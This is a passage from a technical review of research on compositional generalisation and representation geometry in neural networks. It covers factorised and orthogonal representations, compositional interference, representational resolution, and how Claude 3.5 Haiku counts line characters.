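$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token loss, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which applies to layers 2 and 4 of a four-layer model. Training with this penalty reduced the modifier error ($p = 0.00011$) and the connector error ($p = 0.001$), and raised accuracy on the longer commands ($p = 0.023$, across five random seeds). This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the error deliberately.

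But it is doubtful that the measure captures composition. An and Du define the target vector for a modified command as the average of the vectors for the action and the modifier:

$$h_{m(e)} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h_e + h_m)$$

The learned function receives these two vectors as its input, so a linear function can match the target exactly by averaging them, whatever the model has learned about "twice". Any remaining error would depend on how well the function was trained and how large or varied the vectors are. The penalty might have helped simply by keeping the hidden states small, much as weight decay keeps a network's weights small. Training another set of models with a penalty on the size of the hidden states would test this explanation. A fairer target would be the hidden state at the last token of "jump twice", predicted from separate runs of "jump" and "twice".

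An and Du acknowledge that they used synthetic data and small models, and that it is unknown how the measure behaves in large pretrained models. Their models' hidden states have 128 numbers, and all the experiments together took about 30 minutes on an Apple M1 computer, so repeating them with the fairer target would take very little computing time.

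## Which geometry lets parts recombine

When the vector for a combination is close to the sum of the vectors for its parts, the model is building its vectors in a regular way. This doesn't explain why that regularity should help with new combinations. An and Du's homomorphism error was one attempt to connect the two. A theorem about image models goes further, showing that under certain assumptions, a representation that works for every new combination must be a sum of one vector per part, with the vectors for different concepts at right angles. The evidence from language models is weaker. In those models, combinations fail more often when the vectors of their parts point in similar directions.

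### Three cells fix the fourth

A grid has linear factorisation if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector per part. With two colours and two shapes, any three cells then fix the fourth:

$$z_{\text{blue square}} = z_{\text{blue circle}} + z_{\text{red square}} - z_{\text{red circle}}$$

Adding the vectors for the blue circle and the red square gives blue, circle, red and square, and subtracting the red circle leaves blue and square. If the red circle is (3, 1), the blue circle (1, 1) and the red square (3, 4), the blue square must be (1, 4). In the grid of ten colours and ten objects, one full row and one full column (19 cells) determine the other 81.

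Factorisation alone does not guarantee that a probe will work on a held-out cell. Both representations in this table are factorised, but they differ in the angle between the shift from red to blue and the shift from circle to square.

| Cell | Shifts at right angles | Shifts with cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red square | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
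| Blue square | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) |

Suppose we train a maximum-margin colour probe on every cell except the red square. In both columns, the closest red and blue points are (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the probe classifies a point as blue when its first number exceeds 0.5. When the shifts are at right angles, the red square's first number is 0 and the probe classifies it correctly. When the cosine between the shifts is 0.8, the red square's first number is 0.8 and the probe misclassifies it as blue. If we hold out the blue square instead, the probe is correct in both columns. So when the shifts overlap this much, the result depends on which cell we hold out.

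A smaller overlap does less harm. When the cosine is 0.3, the probe classifies each held-out cell correctly, though sometimes with a smaller margin.

### From perfect transfer to right angles

In their 2026 theorem, Uselis and colleagues start from success and work backwards to the geometry. They take a fixed image encoder, train linear read-outs on its vectors, and make three demands:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of the space receives exactly those labels from the read-out.
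- Transferability, as before: training on any permitted set of cells gives a read-out that is right on the whole grid.
- Stability: read-outs trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every value, for every input.

The theorem covers concepts with two values each, so $k$ concepts give a grid of $2^k$ cells. It holds under either of two rules for choosing the training data. The first allows any $2^{k-1}+1$ cells, the smallest number that guarantees both values of every concept appear. The second uses $k+1$ cells, made up of a starting cell and the $k$ cells that differ from it in exactly one concept. With ten concepts, the first rule uses 513 of the 1,024 cells and the second uses 11. With two concepts, both rules use three of the four cells, as in the colour example.

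If all three demands hold, then for every combination $c$

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \;\text{ for } i \neq j$$

where $u_{i,0}$ and $u_{i,1}$ are the vectors for the two values of concept $i$. The argument is easiest to follow for the smaller training sets:

1. Gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the maximum-margin read-out.
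2. Every concept has a lone example on one side, the cell in which that concept was changed. This example lies exactly on the margin.
3. By stability, the read-out is the same whichever cell we start from. Every cell is the lone example for some starting cell, so every cell lies exactly on the margin. The score for colour therefore depends only on the colour.
4. The read-out's weights point along the shortest line from the lone example to the examples on the other side. Comparing two neighbouring starting cells shows that this line ends at the cell that differs in that concept alone. A change from red to blue therefore always adds the same vector, which is linear factorisation.
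5. A change of shape doesn't affect the colour score, so the shape shift is at right angles to the colour weights. Those weights point along the colour shift, so the two shifts are at right angles to each other.

The converse also holds in this setting: a factorised representation with shifts at right angles satisfies the demands.

Stability is a very strong assumption, because two probes trained on different cells of real data will almost never give identical probabilities. Without stability the conclusion fails. Uselis and colleagues construct representations that linear read-outs classify perfectly although a sum of parts accounts for as little as 32% of their variation. Similarly, the probe in the example with cosine 0.3 gets every held-out cell right without any right angle. Compositional generalisation "requires" linear, orthogonal representations, as the paper's title says, only if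 generalisation includes stability. If it has its ordinary meaning of correct answers on held-out combinations, the theorem describes an ideal case, and a model can fall some way short of it and still succeed.

Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. They also acknowledge that the theorem keeps the encoder fixed while the training cells vary, whereas in practice developers train the encoder once on a single dataset.

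### The minimum number of dimensions

A second result, which does not assume stability, is that the vectors must have at least $k$ dimensions if linear read-outs classify all the combinations of $k$ concepts correctly, however many values each concept has. For concepts with two values, each read-out divides the space with one flat boundary. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three such concepts have eight combinations, so two dimensions are too few. In general, $k$ boundaries in $d$ dimensions create at most $\sum_{r=0}^{d}\binom{k}{r}$ regions, which is fewer than the $2^k$ combinations whenever $d<k$.

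The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because the values can lie along a line. Ten colours at positions 1 to 10 on one axis and ten objects at positions 1 to 10 on another give 100 combinations in two dimensions, and linear read-outs can identify all of them. But with so few dimensions, a colour's nearest neighbours score almost as highly as the colour itself. If every correct value must receive one fixed score and every incorrect value another, the minimum rises to $1+k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each, or 19 in this example.

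The bound of at least one dimension per concept applies only if every combination of concepts can occur, including all of them at once. A sentence involves a small fraction of the concepts a language model can represent, so the model never has to represent most combinations, and the bound doesn't rule out superposition.

### How closely image models fit

Uselis and colleagues measured both properties in CLIP and SigLIP, which embed images and captions in a shared space, and in DINO, which learns from images alone. The test images came from three datasets with four to seven concepts each, such as shape, size, colour and position. They estimated the vector for "red" by averaging the vectors of all the red images. They then calculated how much of the variation a sum of such averages explains.

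The raw score can be misleading. In one constructed example, the vectors contained no information about the second concept but still scored 0.991, because the first concept accounted for nearly all the variation. Rescaling the vectors so that every direction varies equally lowered the score to 0.564. Uselis and colleagues therefore rescaled the real vectors too, after keeping only the directions that the probes use.

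On this measure, sums of parts explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the trained models and 12% to 42% in a randomly initialised one, depending on the dataset. The average cosine between the shifts of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the random one. Both results fit the theory only partly, as expected if stability holds only roughly.

They also trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Models with higher factorisation scores had more accurate probes in all three datasets, and the random model came last on both measures. The pattern held across different amounts of training data, though it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum. Because the comparison is between existing models, a third factor, such as better pretraining, could have improved both scores. How well a random baseline performs also depends on the task.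 In Kutluozen and colleagues' test on images of plain 3D shapes, an untrained network did as well as the trained one on held-out cells.

### How many combinations training must cover

The theorem describes a representation that already generalises, but not how a network learns one. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied this by training image networks from scratch to name two attributes, such as colour and shape, while controlling which pairs appeared in training.

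When each attribute had three values and training paired each value with two of its three possible partners, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairs and much worse on new ones. Accuracy at recognising coloured digits, for example, fell by about 78%. In every dataset, though, accuracy on at least one attribute fell by only 3% to 17%. The networks seem to have learned one attribute properly and used it as a cue for the other.

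Performance depended on the share of the grid that training covered:

- Below about 10%, a probe trained on all the combinations could not reliably read the attributes from the network's features.
- From 25% to 75%, such a probe was fully accurate, but the network's own accuracy on new pairs was only 60% to 80%.
- Above 75%, sums of parts explained over 80% of the variation, the shifts were close to right angles, and accuracy on new pairs exceeded 90% in most datasets.

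In the middle range, the features therefore contained the attributes, but not in a form that carried over to new pairs. The reported accuracies on new pairs are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the test data to choose the best checkpoint. They did this deliberately to favor the networks, so the failures are more convincing.

The paper's other main claim is that more images of the same pairs do not help. Four times as many images still left a drop of 60% to 80% on new pairs. But this experiment used only one partner per value. Every red object might be a square and every square red, so no number of images could have distinguished colour from shape. A fairer test would give each value two or more partners and then vary the number of images.

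If an encoder is already factorised, a read-out needs far fewer combinations for training. Uselis and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained on each value with just two partners can label every other pair correctly, provided the part vectors are as independent as possible. For the colour grid, that means 20 of the 100 cells. These cells must also link all the values together. If reds and blues appeared only with cubes and balls, and greens and yellows only with cones and rings, no cell would connect the two groups.

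In tests on pretrained CLIP and DINO models, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on some attributes in every dataset, but no model did so on all attributes. CLIP was better at colour and DINOv2 at shape. A representation may therefore be factorised for some attributes but not others.

These coverage figures come from small grids of images and may not apply to text. Natural data covers much less than 75% of possible combinations. In LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of common adjectives and nouns never appear. A language model that handles new pairings well must therefore have learned to do so from a smaller share of the possible pairings, perhaps because each word also occurs in many other kinds of context.

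### Two ways a read-out can fail on well-separated parts

Even a representation that keeps its parts separate can lead to errors on new combinations. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) shows this for kernel models, which learn a weighted sum of fixed features. A linear probe is a simple example, and some wide neural networks behave nearly the same way. The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

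Under this assumption, the output for a familiar pair is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

where the last term is specific to the pair. For a pair absent from training, the model has learned no such term, and only $f_1 + f_2$ remains. The model can therefore fit any training data, but on new pairs it can only add up one value per part. This rules out tasks such as judging whether two items belong to the same group, given that A matches B and B matches C. It also rules out whether an animal would eat a food, if the representation merely identifies the animal and the food.

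When a task does consist of adding values, a model can still get it wrong, through what Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorisation leak. Suppose the parts stand for the numbers −4 to 4 and the model must output their sum. Training includes every pair that contains a 0. Gradient descent spreads the weight over all the useful features, including the pair-specific ones, so part of each answer ends up in $f_{12}$ and is missing for new pairs. The predictions shrink by a factor

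$$m = \frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

$p$ is the number of values that appear with every partner in training (here only 0, so $p = 1$). $S$ measures how strongly the representation encodes each single part. At $S = 0.5$, it encodes nothing specific to the pair. With $S = 0.4$ and $p = 1$, the factor is 2/3, so the model gives 4.67 for 3 + 4. With $p = 4$ the factor rises to 0.89, and with $S = 0.5$ there is no leak.

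The leak matters when fitting a regression probe to a numerical property. The shrunken predictions still correlate perfectly with the true values, so a study that reports only correlations would miss the error. Plotting predictions for held-out combinations against the true values would show a slope below 1.

The other failure is shortcut bias. In one task, the first feature decides the answer in context 1, and the second feature decides it in context 2. Each feature points to category 1 or category 2. If training leaves out every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1, the answer is category 1 in two thirds of the remaining cases in context 1, and category 2 in two thirds of those in context 2. A model can then get two thirds of the training cases right from the context alone and memorise the rest. In the held-out cases, the context shortcut is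 always wrong. The kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on them, depending on how strongly the representation encoded single parts, pairs and triples.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both failures in ordinary networks trained on pairs and triples of images. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all gave compressed sums for new pairs, and training on more combinations generally reduced the compression. On the context task, all three did worse than chance when training left out every conflicting case, and better than chance when it left out fewer. Neither failure has been tested in language models, where the similarity assumption surely holds only loosely, since "red" is more like "crimson" than like "seven".

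### Predicting failures from the angle between parts

If overlapping directions cause trouble, the angle between two concepts should help predict whether a language model can combine them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this idea. Unlike homomorphism error, which requires hidden states for the combined expressions, their measure, compositional interference, uses only the vectors of the parts:

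$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{i}\,\sum_{j \neq i} \lvert \cos\theta_{ij} \rvert$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant features and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$. The interference is the largest total overlap that any one feature has with the others, divided by $n$. With two features, this is half the cosine of the angle between them, so a cosine of 0.1 gives an interference of 0.05 and a cosine of 0.8 gives 0.4. With three features whose pairwise cosines are 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the feature common to the first two pairs has the highest total, so the interference is 0.9/3 = 0.3.

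The first experiments used small transformers trained on the SCAN commands. The models' hidden states had 8, 12, 32 or 64 dimensions. Each training set had 100,000 examples in total, covering between 4% and 80% of the distinct commands. The vector for "jump" was the average hidden state at that word. In every model with accuracy between 20% and 99%, ranking commands by interference predicted the model's errors better than a random ranking would.

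The relationship was statistically clear but weak for individual commands. The strongest correlation between interference and a correct answer was −0.28, in the 12-dimensional model with 4% coverage. In that model, the frequency of the words in training correlated with a correct answer at −0.11, and their tendency to occur together at −0.14. Interference was the best of the three predictors in 11 of 13 settings.

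A further experiment suggests that much of this signal is shared across models. Lu and colleagues trained 75 usable models on identical data with different random starting weights, then ranked each model's commands by its own interference and by that of each of the other 74. If it made no difference which model the interference came from, a model's own ranking would on average place 38th out of 75 at predicting its failures, counting from the worst. It placed 42nd, a small but statistically significant improvement ($p = 0.008$). Interference measured in one model therefore predicts another model's failures nearly as well as that model's own interference does.

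#### Two-step queries

The experiments on larger models used queries such as "birthyear of the author of 1984", limited to those for which the model could answer both steps separately. The two vectors came from the last tokens of "author of 1984" and "birthyear of George Orwell". A researcher using this method doesn't have to run the combined query, but still has to find the intermediate answer, George Orwell.

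In Llama-3.2-3B, the correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 across bins of queries grouped by interference. Across individual queries it was −0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation across bins is much stronger because averaging within bins removes most of the differences between queries. Interference is therefore useful for choosing a set of difficult test questions, but it only weakly predicts whether the model will answer any one question correctly.

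The table shows how well interference ranks the failures in three models, measured by PR-AUC. A random ranking would score about the same as the failure rate.

| Model | Failure rate | PR-AUC | Correlation for single queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.210 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.207 |

These results depend on a correction. Hidden states cluster by prompt type, and these clusters can dominate the cosine, so Lu and colleagues first subtracted each cluster's average. Without this step, the correlation for single queries in Llama changed sign, to +0.178. The correction is well justified, because interference predicted failure within each cluster even without it, and only the differences between clusters hid the pattern. Still, anyone applying the measure to a new task has to identify the clusters correctly.

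All of this evidence is correlational. Lu and colleagues checked word frequency in SCAN but had no comparable data for the large models, whose training text is mostly unavailable. Queries about obscure people might have similar vectors and also fail often, even if the model can answer each step separately. Much stronger evidence would come from changing the angle between two concepts through further training, then testing whether their combinations become easier or harder for the model.

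#### Facts in other languages

The second task was to recall a fact in another language, which Lu and colleagues treat as combining a fact with a language. They represented the fact by the hidden state for the English question, and the language by the directions along which hidden states vary in ordinary text in that language. In all ten languages they tried, interference predicted which facts Llama-3.2-3B would get wrong, with correlations ranging from −0.29 for Dutch to −0.08 for Chinese.

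In Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, the ranking's score was higher than the failure rate in 19 of 20 cases. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, with a score of 0.226 against a failure rate of 0.237. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, retrieves some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English-centred fact with a language. If so, the angle between the English fact and the Chinese directions would not matter. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the exception could also be chance.

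### Recovering features without right angles

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear probes can perfectly read two overlapping features, meaning features whose directions are not at right angles to each other. The probe for each feature needs to be at right angles to the other feature's direction. This result is a serious mathematical objection to the idea that overlap causes errors.

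For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), their cosine is 0.8. The probe (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", while the probe (0, 1.67) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". Each probe therefore recovers the strength of its own feature exactly, however strong the other is. Garg and colleagues prove that this can work even when the number of features grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, if few features are active at once. The sparse inference studied by Barin-Pacela and colleagues needs even fewer dimensions.

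Lu and colleagues answer that exact recovery requires a noiseless vector and an ideal decoder, and that a language model probably has neither. The example supports their point about noise, mainly when features overlap heavily. The probes for "cat" and "happy" have a length of 1.67, against 1 for features at right angles, so they amplify noise by that factor. Suppose each number in the hidden state has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the probe must decide whether a feature's strength is 0 or 1. It errs about 5% of the time when the features are at right angles, 5% at a cosine of 0.1 and 16% at a cosine of 0.8.

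Their argument about the decoder is less persuasive. The mathematics guarantees that a good decoder exists, but not that the model's next layer has learned it. Lu and colleagues prove that if every probe differs from the ideal one by at most $\eta$, the error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \eta\, k\, \lVert A_{\text{active}} \rVert_2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the ideal decoder, $k$ is the number of active features and the last factor grows as their directions become more alike. For two features of length 1, that factor is $\sqrt{1+|\cos|}$, which rises only from 1.05 at a cosine of 0.1 to 1.34 at 0.8. This is an upper limit, not a prediction, and the difference seems too small to explain much.

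They also did not measure the noise in a real hidden state or check whether failed queries had lost one of their parts. The correlations are consistent with interference damaging the parts, but they would look much the same if the parts survived and the model failed at a later step.

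## Measuring how finely a representation separates values, and what that limits

Interference arises between different concepts, such as an author and a year of birth. A representation can also fail within a single concept by giving nearby values, such as navy and royal blue, almost the same vector. The representational resolution of a set of hidden states is how finely it separates nearby values. This resolution limits what a read-out can do with any combination, familiar or new.

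### The basic limit

If "navy cube" and "royal blue cube" produced exactly the same hidden state at "cube", no read-out of that state could treat them differently, however much training data it had. In practice, hidden states vary with the rest of the sentence, so what matters is the distance between the two values relative to that variation. Suppose their average vectors are $\delta$ apart, and normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction surrounds each average. The best read-out puts its boundary halfway between the averages and errs only when the noise carries a vector more than $\delta/2$ towards the wrong side. If both values are equally common, its accuracy is

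$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Accuracy is 69% when $\delta/\sigma$ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 98% when it is 4. The formula also works backwards. A probe that separates navy from royal blue with 84% accuracy implies that $\delta/\sigma$ is about 2, a figure one can compare across layers and models. A probe trained on too few examples will underestimate it.

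Composite concepts need more resolution than their parts because every part has to be right. If a read-out identifies each of five attributes with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 77% of the time. Getting all five right 95% of the time requires 99% accuracy on each, which means raising $\delta/\sigma$ from about 3.3 to 4.6.

This limit applies to one hidden state, not the whole model. Even if the state at "cube" encodes only "blue", a later layer can attend to "navy" again and recover the exact shade. The model may therefore answer correctly even when a probe at "cube" cannot distinguish navy from other blues.

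### A trade-off between identifying and comparing

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bound by Semanticity* that finer resolution conflicts with generalisation, and they prove this for a simple model of how a system compares values.

The model sees several items and a cue, and has to choose one of the items. In the similarity task, the cue is a new value and the right answer is the item closest to it. Given blue and orange, for example, the cue teal should lead to blue. In the identification task, the cue is one of the items, so blue should lead to blue. The similarity task is their measure of generalisation. In both tasks, the model chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to a similarity function $g$:

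$$P(\text{choose } x_i) = \frac{g(x_i, p)}{\sum_k g(x_k, p)}$$

where $p$ is the cue. In the simplest case, $g$ is 1 for values within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other and 0 for values further apart. If every item is out of range, the model guesses. Nurisso and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ the resolution, but a larger $\varepsilon$ makes nearby values harder to tell apart, so "similarity range" is a clearer name.

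Let $b$ be the share of all values that lie within range of the cue. With two items, the results follow from counting cases:

- In the similarity task, the model is right whenever exactly one item is in range, which has probability $2b(1-b)$. Otherwise it guesses and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore $\tfrac12 + b - b^2$.
- In the identification task, the matching item is always in range. The other item is also in range with probability $b$, and then the model has to guess between them. Its accuracy is $1 - b/2$.

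In some spaces, $b$ differs from one cue to another. On a line, for instance, a value near the end has fewer neighbours than one in the middle. Theorem 1 covers this general case, with $\langle b\rangle$ as the average of $b$ over all cues:

$$p_S = \tfrac12 + \langle b\rangle - \langle b\rangle^2 - \mathrm{Var}(b), \qquad p_I = 1 - \tfrac12\langle b\rangle$$

Here $p_S$ is accuracy on the similarity task and $p_I$ is accuracy on the identification task. The variance is zero in a homogeneous space, such as colours spread evenly around a circle. The table gives the results for such a space and those from a second formula for more than two items.

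| Share in range, $b$ | Similarity, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Similarity, 8 items | Identification, 8 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With two items, a very short range makes identification nearly perfect but leaves most cues with no item in range, so the model mostly guesses in the similarity task. Lengthening the range improves the similarity score until the range covers half the space. Beyond that, both items are usually in range, and both scores fall.

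Eight items make the problem much worse. At $b = 0.5$, the matching item competes with an average of 3.5 others that look equally similar, so accuracy on identification drops to 0.25. For large numbers of items it falls in proportion to $1/n$:

$$p_I^{\,n} = \frac{1-(1-b)^n}{nb}$$

A range that works well for comparing two items therefore works poorly for eight, where $b = 0.1$ gives better results on both tasks. Nurisso and colleagues propose that this explains why people and large models struggle with several objects at once.

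### What the simplified similarity function leaves out

The theorem assumes that every value has its own representation, so the hidden state loses no information and the limit comes entirely from how the model compares values. A probe might therefore separate navy from royal blue perfectly in a model that, according to the theorem, confuses them.

The trade-off that Nurisso and colleagues call universal holds for any homogeneous space, but it depends on the shape of the similarity function. If similarity declines steadily from 1 to 0 within the range instead of staying at 1, their formula for a circle gives 0.80 for similarity and 0.85 for identification at $b = 0.5$, compared with 0.75 for both. If similarity declines exponentially and never reaches a floor, both scores approach 1 as the decline gets steeper. The trade-off therefore requires similarity to become indistinguishable from noise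 beyond some distance. Nurisso and colleagues also state this requirement, and list rounding errors and computational noise among the possible causes.

Identification errors also depend on the rule for choosing an item. When similarity declines steadily, the matching item has a similarity of 1 and every other item has less, so a model that always chose the most similar item would never fail at identification, whatever its range. All the identification errors in that version of the theory come from assuming that the model chooses at random in proportion to similarity. Attention with sharply peaked weights behaves more like always choosing the best match, so the theory may overstate the problem for transformers.

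Finally, the theory treats each item as a single point, but composite concepts have several attributes. Nurisso and colleagues simulated spaces with up to eight circular attributes. With a fixed range, adding attributes quickly improved identification but worsened similarity judgements. To see why, suppose as a simplification that two items count as similar only if they are within range on every attribute, and that the range covers half of each. With five attributes, only 3% of combinations are in range, which gives 0.53 for similarity and 0.98 for identification. To cover half of the combinations again, the range would have to cover 87% of each attribute. The simulations also suggest that adding attributes makes the trade-off milder if the model can lengthen its range in this way.

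Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge that their theory concerns non-compositional representations, so it does not explain compositional generalisation. It models judging which of two known points lies nearer to a third, which is a different problem from handling a held-out combination, and it does not describe how a phrase's vector is built from its words.

### Tests in small networks and image models

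The first test used a small network that compresses 50 points on a circle into 10 dimensions and then reconstructs them:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output can be read as the similarity between two points. When Nurisso and colleagues trained the network only to reconstruct its input, identification improved but similarity judgements did not. When they trained it on the similarity task, both improved at first. Then the range shrank, and identification kept improving while similarity judgements got worse, even though the training rewarded those judgements.

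The network developed a limited range without being designed to, because training gave distant points negative similarities, which ReLU turned into zeros. Similarity declined roughly linearly with distance, and the formula for a steady decline fitted the results well. When the points lay on a line segment instead of a circle, similarity scores were lower, as the variance term predicts.

The second test fine-tuned ResNet-50, a convolutional image network, on photographs of 200 bird species. One part of the training objective rewarded naming the species, and the other rewarded placing related species close together. Nurisso and colleagues varied their balance and counted two images as similar if their vectors were closer than a threshold. At intermediate thresholds, weighting relatedness heavily improved similarity judgements by up to 25% but typically reduced identification by 10–20%. It also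 improved results on species absent from training.

In a narrow range of thresholds, however, a moderate weight on relatedness improved both scores. A real network can therefore gain resolution without giving up generalisation. This is consistent with the theorem, because a network that falls short of the best possible trade-off can still improve on both.

The evidence from vision-language models is less direct. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were given images with four black shapes near the corners and asked to name the one closest to a red cross. Both were reliable only when the cross was near a shape. But crosses far from every shape also tend to be nearly the same distance from two or more of them, so any imprecise way of comparing distances would produce a similar pattern.

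In a better test, models were given 4 to 12 coloured squares, each labelled with a letter, and had to choose the one most like a target square. They chose correctly less often as the number of squares grew, and the general version of the eight-item formula could be fitted to this decline. The models' scores for wrong letters also fell as the difference in hue grew and then levelled off, as a limited range predicts. However, the models could have made some of these errors by attaching a colour to the wrong letter rather than by confusing colours, and the fit does not distinguish between the two.

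### Years of birth in language models

For text, Nurisso and colleagues gave three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters the birth years of two people and asked which person was born closer to a third year. Accuracy dropped as the third year got further from the other two, and they estimate a range of about 70 to 80 years.

Some of this drop would occur even if the range were not limited. Suppose the question asks about 1900 and the two people were born in 1580 and 1620, which are 320 and 280 years away. If similarity were one divided by distance, it would never reach a noise floor, but the model would still choose the right person only 53% of the time.

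The same models also provide evidence against the theory. In another experiment, they were given the birth years of 2 to 100 people, all between 800 and 1599, and had to say who was born in a given year. A range of 75 years on either side covers about 19% of that period, so the formula predicts 47% accuracy with 10 people and 5% with 100. All three models did well, and their accuracy declined only slowly as the number of people grew. A transformer can presumably find a repeated year by matching its tokens exactly, without comparing years. On the similarity version, no model exceeded 70% accuracy.

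These models seem worse at comparing distant years, but the predicted harm to identification did not appear. Nurisso and colleagues write that demonstrating the trade-off in large models is "still outstanding".

### Emotions at three levels of detail

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) measures how finely a model separates emotions, directly from its hidden states. The emotion in a sentence is a composite concept because it usually depends on several words, and it can be labeled coarsely or finely. The study uses 36,308 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset. Each comment has one of 28 labels (27 emotions and neutral), which also group into seven families and four sentiment classes. For example, nervousness belongs to the fear family and the negative class.

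They asked seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to identify the emotion, and took the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. They clustered these states without using the labels, and counted how many clusters it took to get within 5% of the best agreement with each set of labels. They also trained linear probes on the states. The table gives the range across the seven models. Macro F1 averages the score over all classes, so rare emotions count as much as common ones.

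| Labels | Clusters needed | Probe macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 emotions | 13–17 | 0.360–0.404 |
| 7 families | 3–6 | 0.514–0.556 |
| 4 sentiment classes | 2–4 | 0.623–0.654 |

In every model, the comments divided most clearly into just two clusters, which largely separated positive from negative comments (balanced accuracy 78% to 84%). The finer clusters often combined some emotions, especially fear and nervousness. Iyer and colleagues call this pattern overcompression.

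The clusters do not show that the models have lost the finer distinctions, although the name suggests it. Clustering finds the largest differences between vectors, but a small difference can still be very reliable. Suppose that positive and negative comments are 6 units apart, fear and nervousness are 2 units apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The clearest division is between positive and negative, but $\delta/\sigma$ for fear and nervousness is 8, so a probe would almost never confuse them. Iyer and colleagues accept that some of the fine detail remains, since the probes recover some of it. The average vectors of the 28 emotions also spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions, far more than the one dimension that a positive-negative axis would need.

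The probe scores are a better measure of resolution, but the drop from four classes to 28 has several causes. More classes leave more room for error, and the rarest classes have few examples. Grief has only 39 comments, about six of them in the test set. People also disagree about some of the labels, including nervousness. An F1 of about 0.4 should therefore be read as a lower bound on the detail present. Training probes to separate single pairs, such as fear and nervousness, would give a direct estimate of $\delta/\sigma$, but Iyer and colleagues point out that they did not do this.

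As with split words, the last position gave better results than averaging over tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, agreement between clusters and the 28 labels was 0.171 at the last position of the prompt and 0.045 for the average over the comment, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The study provides no evidence about new combinations, because Iyer and colleagues split the comments at random and the labels do not form a grid of combinations.

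### Counting characters along a curve

The most detailed measurement of resolution in a language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters so far in the current line, for lines of up to 150 characters. A model needs this count to continue text whose lines break at a fixed width. No single token contains the count, because it depends on the length of every token since the last line break, and tokens do not come with their lengths marked.

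A linear regression on the hidden states after layer 1 predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Counts spread evenly from 1 to 150 have a standard deviation of 43, so this $R^2$ still leaves a typical error of about 5 characters. A separate set of classification probes had the same error. If the errors are normally distributed, a read-out can distinguish counts that differ by 20 with 98% accuracy, counts that differ by 10 with 84%, and neighbouring counts with only 54%. A high $R^2$ over a wide range therefore does not guarantee good resolution between neighbouring values, and studies of numerical concepts should report both $R^2$ and this resolution.

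Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count and found that six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the 150 averages. Within those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, which the researchers call a manifold, rather than a straight line. They explain the curve as a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts reasonably far apart while using only a few dimensions. Spacing 150 counts well apart on a straight line would require vectors of hugely different lengths, which transformers handle badly because they normalise their vectors. Giving each count its own dimension would use up too much of the residual stream.

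Because of this bending, vectors for nearby counts are similar, vectors for counts further apart have negative cosines, and vectors for counts further apart still have positive cosines again. In the theory of a limited range, by contrast, similarity simply declines with distance and then levels off.

#### How the model gets more detail than one position holds

Haiku places its line breaks well despite the error of 5 characters because it bases the decision on the number of characters left, rather than relying on that one vector. It works out this number by comparing the current count with the line width. The width is represented only at the line-break tokens, and certain attention heads fetch it from there when the current count gets close to the width.

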